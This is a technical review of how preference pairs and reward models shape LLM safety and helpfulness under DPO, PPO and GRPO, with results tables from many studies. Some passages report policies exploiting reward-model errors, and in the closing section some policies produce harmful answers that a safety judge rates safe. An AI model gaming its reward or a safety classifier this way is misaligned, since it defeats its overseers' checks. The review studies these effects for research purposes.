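Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Only the responses in the pairs differed. To test safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common test set for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). GPT-4o graded the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

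The table averages the results over the six models. The last column uses a cruder test, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success | Range over models | Keyword test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% | 85.7% |
| Larger model's answer | Model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% | 85.0% |
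| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% | 77.3% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% | 63.2% |
| Original pair from the dataset | Original pair | 25.7% | 4–41% | 73.7% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22.2% | 4–39% | 36.3% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3% | 1–29% | 54.2% |

Attack success rates were lowest in all six models when the model being trained wrote all the answers and a reward model chose the best and worst to form each pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own output.

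The table better supports a narrower conclusion, that answers from other models seem to do little harm unless the author of a response predicts whether it was chosen or rejected. The big drop, from about 55% to under 30%, separates the first three recipes from the rest. In those three, the trained model wrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones. The original dataset pairs, which other models wrote, did far better.

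Pairs built from the model's own answers have a less certain lead over pairs from the eleven-model pool. They score eight points higher on average when GPT-4o does the grading, but the pool does as well or better on the keyword test for every model. This is probably because models trained on the pool refuse more often in stock phrases, while models trained on their own answers more often avoid harm in some other way.

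### Shortcuts in the pairs

The proposed explanation is that DPO learned superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but it fell slowly on the model's own pairs. A linear classifier could also distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. A model can lower the loss on such pairs by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning which answers are dangerous. DPO's weighting would make this worse, because it gives a pair little weight once the margin is large, even if the margin comes from style alone.

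However, nobody has found the cue. Wang and colleagues tried three fixes on the pairs with human-preferred chosen responses. The attack success rate was 51% without any fix, 49% when they matched the lengths of the two responses, 60% when they removed leftover formatting, and 53% when they matched how closely the responses addressed the prompt.

Bad labels could also explain part of the result. In the three worst recipes, nobody checked whether the chosen response was better than the rejected one. The model had already been through SFT on 50,000 safety examples, so its own answer must sometimes have been a sound refusal, but these recipes marked it as rejected. The team describes a version in which a reward model ranks GPT-4o's answer against the model's own. Results for that version would help to separate the two explanations, but they are missing from the full table of safety results. The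 table also has no row for the models before DPO, so we can't tell whether the poor pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

The same recipes made almost no difference to general ability. When they used 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts instead of the safety prompts, each model's average score on five multiple-choice tests varied by at most two points across recipes. These tests don't require the model to write anything, so its written answers could easily have changed without affecting the scores, but a developer who relied on the tests would have had no warning of the safety problem.

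Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, also came to prefer responses written by the model itself. They built a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model for the Chinese video platform Bilibili and compared two sources of chosen refusals. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training it to prefer them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. Refusals that the model wrote itself, when the system prompt told it to refuse, had neither side effect. The report gives no figures for this comparison. The models in *More is Less* refused too little rather than too much, so the same remedy may have worked for different reasons.

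### Likelihood displacement

Training on a model's own responses can also do harm if the two responses in a pair are too similar. When DPO makes both less likely, the probability they lose goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and study which responses gain from it.

The first experiments used one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In one, DPO trained a model with 1 billion parameters to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This displacement isn't always harmful. When DPO trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place.

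The cause is how a language model scores words. It turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares this with a stored vector for each word. The better the match, the more likely the word. DPO on a one-word pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose, for simplicity, that words differ only in how negative they are, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is −1, so training moves the text's vector towards the "Yes" end of the scale. A move of one unit changes the scores by −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

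For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the vectors the model computes along the chosen response, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The team trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and in the groups with low scores they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

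The next experiment was meant to make two models safer. Versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already had some safety training each wrote two answers to every unsafe request in the SORRY-Bench test set. A judge model identified the refusals, which counted as better than any other answer. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so the usual trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops.

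### Filtering the pairs or changing the loss

Razin and colleagues tested one remedy that changed the data and another that changed the loss. In the first, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. In the second, they kept all the pairs and added an SFT term, −log π(y⁺|x), which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Both prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

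Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when the filter kept more. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone also reduced refusals. A developer could therefore try a simpler filter that keeps only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. Human-labelled answers from a range of other models caused no displacement. The loss still mattered, since the SFT term made a harmful dataset safe to use. But switching from DPO to the closely related IPO was not enough, because IPO showed the same displacement in the one-word experiments.

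These results differ from those in *More is Less*, where the model's own pairs were the safest, probably because the starting models were different. Gemma and Llama already refused most unsafe requests, so two sampled responses were usually both refusals. The models in *More is Less* had only been through SFT, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers, so more of their pairs probably set a safe answer against a harmful one. Wang and colleagues also found that attack success was lowest at moderate separability, and higher when a linear classifier could hardly tell the two responses apart or could do so almost perfectly. For safety, the two responses in a pair should therefore differ clearly in harm and as little as possible in other ways.

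Using more preference pairs also helps. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO on growing numbers of safety pairs. The model resisted jailbreaks better as the number rose, and pairs filtered for contrast worked better than the original ones.

A model can also learn its DPO pairs perfectly without changing in any way that a user would notice. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on two generations of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training margin reached a perfect 1.0, but the model's answers did not change. This is possible because the loss compares two particular texts. If the model would almost never write either of them, making one a thousand times more likely than the other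 has no visible effect. This explanation is plausible because at least one attempt used pairs that the model had not written.

SFT on safety examples worked after DPO had failed. On 218 held-out requests, the 95% confidence interval for the final model's safety score started at 94.1%, above the intervals of all four other Portuguese models compared. The training margin is therefore a poor guide to safety, and a team that relies on it alone could release a model that has learned nothing useful from its preference pairs.

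### The case for better chosen responses

Safety pairs need a clear contrast in harm. For general ability, researchers disagree about whether the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than the quality of the chosen one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters more. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on prompts from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst.

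When the chosen response was always the best one in UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response from the worst to the second best lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 36.5 to 33.6. When the rejected response was always the worst one, changing the chosen response from the second worst to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen response's quality, because a better chosen response also widens the gap to a fixed rejected one.

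A further set of runs separates the two factors. The quality scores come from the reward model, and higher (less negative) is better.

| What changed | Chosen quality | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Better chosen responses, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Wider gap, better chosen responses | −2.98 in both | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
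| Wider gap, weaker chosen responses | −3.56 in both | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

Improving the chosen responses raised scores by seven to nine points, while widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses raised them by about one. Improving the chosen responses had a smaller effect on other tests, adding about two points to the average across MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge), IFEval (which checks whether a model follows precise instructions) and GSM8K.

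If the chosen responses are good enough, the rejected ones may add little. Pan and colleagues also ran plain SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses. It scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as DPO's 36.5, but only 57.1 on TruthfulQA, where DPO scored 62.2.

### The case for a larger gap

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can improve by learning from two responses that are both worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute has since used this method, called delta learning, to train OLMo 3.

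In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged. The model had learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, and it went far beyond the numbers in the examples.

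In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. The standard Tülu 3 preference data use responses from strong models and labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge.

| Training data for DPO | Average over 11 benchmarks | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses |
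|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | Several stronger models |

The cheaper pairs worked as well as the more expensive ones. Accurate labels added little. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and relabelling the Qwen pairs with it gave an average of 62.9.

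The team tested how large the gap should be by pairing seven Qwen models of different sizes in all 21 possible ways and having GPT-4o score samples of their responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than the SFT model. In those two runs, the probabilities of both responses fell, as in likelihood displacement, and both responses were much better than what the model could write itself.

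Geng and colleagues also proved a simple version of the result for logistic regression, a basic model that sorts inputs into two classes. Picture the student, its two teachers and the correct rule as arrows, with accuracy depending on the angle to the correct arrow. The better teacher's arrow minus the worse one's points partly in the correct direction, even if each teacher alone points mostly elsewhere. In high dimensions the rest of that difference is usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so it does little harm if training stops in time. The useful part of the signal is

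(a_c − a_r) · (1 − a_s²)

where a_c, a_r and a_s are the cosines of the angles between the correct arrow and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1, the signal is 0.128 for a student at 0.6 but only about 0.02 for one at 0.95. Weak teachers can still help a strong student, but less as it approaches perfection.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the chosen responses as a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. However, training an SFT model to prefer Qwen 1.5B's answers to those of a smaller model raised the SFT model's average score by 2.1 points, even though Qwen 1.5B had scored 11.4 points below the SFT model.

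Their own formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss also allows for this:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x) )^(1/β)

π_chosen and π_rejected are the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from. Suppose 60% of chosen responses include a safety warning, compared with 40% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's. At the optimum, a policy trained with β at 1 would include the warning 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio of π_chosen to π_rejected is raised to the tenth power, and the share rises above 99.9%. A real model never reaches this optimum, but a small β lets a policy go well beyond its chosen examples, as the model with 81 headings did.

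The results may well agree on the relative importance of quality and gap. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters until it reaches the level of the model being trained, and adds little after that. UltraFeedback includes answers from many older, weaker models, so the low-quality chosen responses in the other study were probably below that level. The gaps in that study may also have been large enough already that widening them would help little under either account. Confirming this would require scoring the SFT model's own answers and both sets of pairs with one judge, because the two teams measured quality on different scales.

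A third study with the same starting model supports the combined view. Melikidze and colleagues collected answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from 30 models and compared ways of picking two for DPO. Two methods that usually picked two strong answers raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.3 and 1.6 points, while random pairs raised it by 4.6. Methods that paired a strong answer with a much weaker one raised it by 11 to 14 points. Good chosen responses are therefore not enough when the rejected ones are too close in quality.

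Both rules should be tested before they are applied to safety. The pairs that did so badly in *More is Less*, which preferred responses from GPT-4o or a larger model over the trained model's own, had both a large gap and a strong chosen response. Delta learning also labels responses by which model wrote them, with no apparent harm to scores on the general benchmarks.

### Contradictory pairs and smaller datasets

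Popular datasets contain many pairs with doubtful labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an independent reward model to score both responses in every pair of five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, the model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The remaining pairs aren't necessarily mislabeled, because reward models make mistakes and some pairs are nearly ties. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which covers only programming, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to recognize.

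The team then tried to build a better dataset from the five. The first version kept pairs with well-written prompts, a chosen response that the reward model also preferred, and a high score for that response. It had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than the Tülu 3 data. Llama 3.1 8B trained on it averaged 54.2 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for the Tülu 3 data, but did worse on programming and instruction following. The filter had cut the share of requests for information by about 20 percentage points. Adding 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs raised the average to 55.4, and adding 3,000 more on information and reasoning raised it to 56.0.

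The final dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, yet all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tested scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with it. The mixture of tasks mattered as well as the quality of individual pairs. But the team chose the additions after seeing which benchmarks the first version did badly on, and reported results on the same benchmarks, so the lead may be smaller on new tasks. They also used the same training settings for every dataset. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings can change with the dataset, so some of the gaps may come from the settings.

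Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, filtered far more heavily. Mistral 7B wrote 54,236 answers, and three copies of a judge model scored them for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. The team kept only the 1,871 answers that were either good on all three counts or bad on all three, and trained the model on them with KTO, which needs no pairs. The trained model scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades conversations from 1 to 10. It scored 7.25 when trained with KTO on 20,000 ordinary examples, and 7.10 when trained with KTO on 1,871 of its own answers picked at random. The last comparison is the most informative, because the same model wrote both sets of answers and the sets are the same size.

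The advantage over larger datasets is less impressive than it looks. Mistral scored 7.41 before any of this training, and KTO on 20,000 examples lowered that score, as did DPO and SimPO on 10,000 pairs. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited the small dataset better. The filtered data did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score. Filtering also lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness judge penalized long derivations.

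Melikidze and colleagues offer better evidence that a small dataset can be enough. They introduce two methods for picking pairs with a large expected gap. Training with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs or the original UltraFeedback pairs. The methods reduce the number of labels needed but not the computing, since 30 models first had to answer every prompt.

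### Pairs that suit only one algorithm

Under DPO, the best pairs in that study came from a version of delta learning that always used Qwen 3 32B's response as the preferred one and Qwen 3 0.6B's as the rejected one. These pairs raised the benchmark average by 13.7 points, compared with 12.7 and 12.0 for the two new methods. The same pairs did much worse under IPO and SimPO. Random pairs and pairs chosen by the UltraFeedback method did much better under those losses than under DPO, but only when the datasets were large. The ranking of datasets therefore depended on the loss, unlike in the Tülu 2.5 experiments, where five datasets kept the same order under DPO and PPO.

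The team blames the failures on a lack of variety, since two models wrote every pair, and suggests that IPO and SimPO are more prone to drift and overspecialize. Poor tuning is not an obvious explanation, because the team searched for good settings for each training method. However, Geng and colleagues report that delta learning also worked with SimPO on their pairs, which came from models much closer in size. The two new methods drew on all 30 models and stayed near the top under all three losses, which makes them a safer choice for a developer who hasn't chosen an algorithm.

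The Qwen pairs were even less suitable for training a reward model. Training on them raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, by 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs and 29.5 for the original UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model can do well in training on the Qwen pairs by learning to recognize the larger Qwen model's style, which is little help in judging answers from other sources. PPO and GRPO usually depend on a reward model, so a developer who picked the dataset with the best DPO score could end up with the worst of these for reinforcement learning.

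## Better reward models with the algorithm held fixed

Under PPO or GRPO, a bad enough reward model ruins the policy. But once the reward model is reasonably accurate, further improvements barely change average benchmark scores. They matter more for mathematics, and for safety when developers design the reward with safety in mind.

### Four reward models in the same PPO set-up

Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, and used each one to train Tülu 2 13B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. At each size, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs, over four times as many as in UltraFeedback.

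They also tested the reward models directly, with RewardBench and best-of-16 sampling. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two ready-made responses. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 answers, the reward model picks one, and the benchmark scores that answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
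|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Training the 13B reward model on the mix raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower. The four policies are within 1.2 points of each other, and some of that spread is probably noise. Elsewhere in the paper, a run with the same set-up as the first row averages 61.7 instead of 62.2. The algorithm wasn't quite fixed, since the 70B runs used a KL coefficient of 0.0325 and the 13B runs used 0.05.

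On the same data, PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO, twice the gain from the best reward model. These results therefore don't support the claim that reward quality matters more than the algorithm for the overall average.

### Mathematics depends on the prompts too

The 70B UltraFeedback reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%. This 5-point gain is twice the largest lead in mathematics (2.5 points) that Ivison and colleagues report for PPO over DPO.

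The 70B reward model trained on the mix gave more puzzling results. In best-of-16 sampling it raised GSM8K accuracy from 46.0% to 67.5%, the best result of the four, so it could pick out correct solutions. But PPO with the same reward model reached only 51.5%.

The training prompts may be part of the reason, because a reward model can improve the policy's math only when the policy is answering math problems. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO again with three sets of prompts: GSM8K training problems, math prompts gathered from several datasets, and a random sample from UltraFeedback. With the GSM8K problems, both 70B reward models improved the policy substantially, and the best run reached 62%, up from 46% after SFT. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with either set of math prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, probably because it had not learned to judge math answers.

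The 62% is close to a best case because the training and test problems come from the same collection. But PPO can use these extra prompts without new preference labels, which offline DPO cannot do.

When Ivison and colleagues replaced part of UltraFeedback with targeted math and coding prompts, the overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of the four reward models. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the same change cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. This loss is far larger than any difference between their reward models.

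### High scores on other models' responses

A benchmark like RewardBench tests a reward model on responses that other models wrote, but PPO uses it to score the policy's own responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this difference matters. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

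Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with results in best-of-16 sampling. The team then used 17 reward models in PPO, starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The SFT version averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and the DPO version averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3, with training prompts that match PPO's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
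| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tülu 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu 3, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine well-matched reward models differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO differed by at most 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, near the bottom of the nine. DPO's score of 60.3 falls within the range of the PPO policies, so the choice between PPO and DPO made little difference with any of these reward models.

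Reward quality mattered much more below a score of about 50. The team made the three poor reward models by training them on flipped preferences. Training with the worst of them lowered the policy's score by 16 points, more than any difference between PPO and DPO in the Tülu experiments.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training alone seems to be enough to limit the gains. Lowering the KL coefficient did not close the gap. Best-of-16 sampling may hide the problem because it never changes the policy, while PPO keeps moving the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their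 own base model, so PPO could be optimizing for resemblance to Llama as well as quality.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

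### Too little spread in the scores

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together. Suppose it gives the warning about bleach 0.52, the bare refusal 0.51 and the cheerful yes 0.50. The order is right, but with gaps this small, PPO only weakly favours one answer over another. A second reward model gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. It wrongly ranks the refusal below the cheerful yes, but it scores the warning, the best answer, so far above the other two that PPO moves the policy strongly towards it.

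Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this spread as the reward variance:

variance for prompt x = average of ( r(x, y) − mean reward )², over responses y that the policy writes

They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

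The experiment testing the theory used a strong existing reward model as the source of true preferences and trained Pythia 2.8B with a simple relative of PPO. Five reward models were trained on different proportions of on-policy pairs and ready-made UltraFeedback pairs. Another kept the true ranking but compressed the gaps between scores. All the rewards were put on a common scale so that their variances are comparable.

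| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial reward with compressed gaps,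 and the correlations are all rough because they come from only a handful of reward models.

The table also shows that benchmark accuracy can be misleading. Of the reward models trained on pairs, the one trained without on-policy responses was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own responses.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but no matching increase in the true reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can hold for every developer.

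### Over-optimization

Slow learning is a problem early in training. Later, the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimization at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

They avoided the cost of human labels by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90% of them. PPO then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores, while the gold model tracked the true quality. The results fit a simple curve:

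gold reward = d · ( a − b · log d ), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Beyond a divergence of about 55, the policy is worse than when it started. If b falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and occurs at a divergence of 20.

A larger reward model mainly lowers b and leaves a almost unchanged, so the policy can train for longer and end up better. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because reward models trained on fewer did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but making four passes over the same ones did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data.

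The KL penalty, which is part of the algorithm, did not raise the best gold reward achievable at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early. This is some of the best evidence that reward quality matters more than the details of the optimizer, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings. The labels also lacked the noise and disagreement of human judgements, and the gold score measured overall quality, not harm.

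Over-optimization does not necessarily show up on every benchmark. When Ivison and colleagues extended PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model to three epochs, scores peaked after half an epoch on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and after one epoch on GSM8K, but kept improving on AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval 2 score was also highest at the lowest KL penalty they tried, while math performance was worse at that setting. This is probably because GPT-4 both judges AlpacaEval 2 and labelled the UltraFeedback pairs.

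This makes it hard to say how much reward quality matters for helpfulness. The policy trained with the 70B reward model that used the mix scored about five points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the other three policies, a larger gap than PPO's average lead of 3.4 points over DPO on that benchmark. If AlpacaEval 2 is a fair measure of helpfulness, the reward model mattered more than the algorithm. But the same policy was no better on the overall average, and the gain might not appear with a judge that has different preferences.

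### DPO over-optimizes too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can also be wrong about responses outside the data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarization data. They used three direct methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each.

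As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell, and the formula from the PPO study fitted these curves well. With a small β, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two losses, and showed little or no decline at 6.9B. So the loss matters here, at least when β is badly chosen.

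This happens because the pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose one labeller prefers the bleach warning to the bare refusal, another prefers the refusal, and no pair includes the cheerful yes. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of both labelled answers by the same factor. A policy can satisfy this by splitting its probability between them, but also by making both very rare and almost always giving the cheerful yes. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, so they allow many such solutions.

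For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### Rewards designed for safety

In Ivison's experiments, better reward models barely improved safety. On RewardBench's safety questions, the 13B reward model scored 52.2 when trained on UltraFeedback and 85.9 when trained on the mix. But in best-of-16 sampling, the XSTest score rose only from 84.6 to 86.2. Policies trained with the two UltraFeedback reward models had safety scores of 91.8 and 91.9, compared with 91.8 for the SFT model. UltraFeedback's labels concern helpfulness and honesty, and the SFT model was already fairly safe, so PPO had little to improve.

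Results are very different when both the reward and the prompts target harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced general human judgements about safety with written rules at OpenAI. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements applies to a response, such as "refuses", "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The total reward is then

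total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are mostly these probabilities, and the weights w come from ranked synthetic examples. For a request that the model should refuse outright, a brief apology and refusal ranks above a lecture, and both rank above compliance. Researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only for helpfulness. The model trained on human safety feedback was about as safe as the one trained with the rules, but it scored lowest because it refused many more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues attribute some of the faults in the human data to vague instructions. For example, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm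 that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The rules also need a capable grader. Accuracy on the individual statements ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) compared six safety rewards under GRPO. Most used a commercial judge called Jev, which estimates the probability that a response helps someone cause harm. On harmful prompts, the main reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, the model lost reward for refusing and, in one version, gained it for being helpful. That version cut the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

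The form of the reward mattered even with the same judge. Lee and colleagues also tried a reward of one when Jev's estimated probability of harm was below 50%, and zero otherwise. In both Llama runs with this reward, the policy produced more harmful answers that Jev rated safe with high confidence. In all 11 runs that used the probability itself as the reward, such answers became rarer, according to a separate judge, but didn't disappear. Before any training, Jev had confidently rated 11% of the harmful responses in a human-labelled test set as safe, and other safety classifiers missed many of the same ones.

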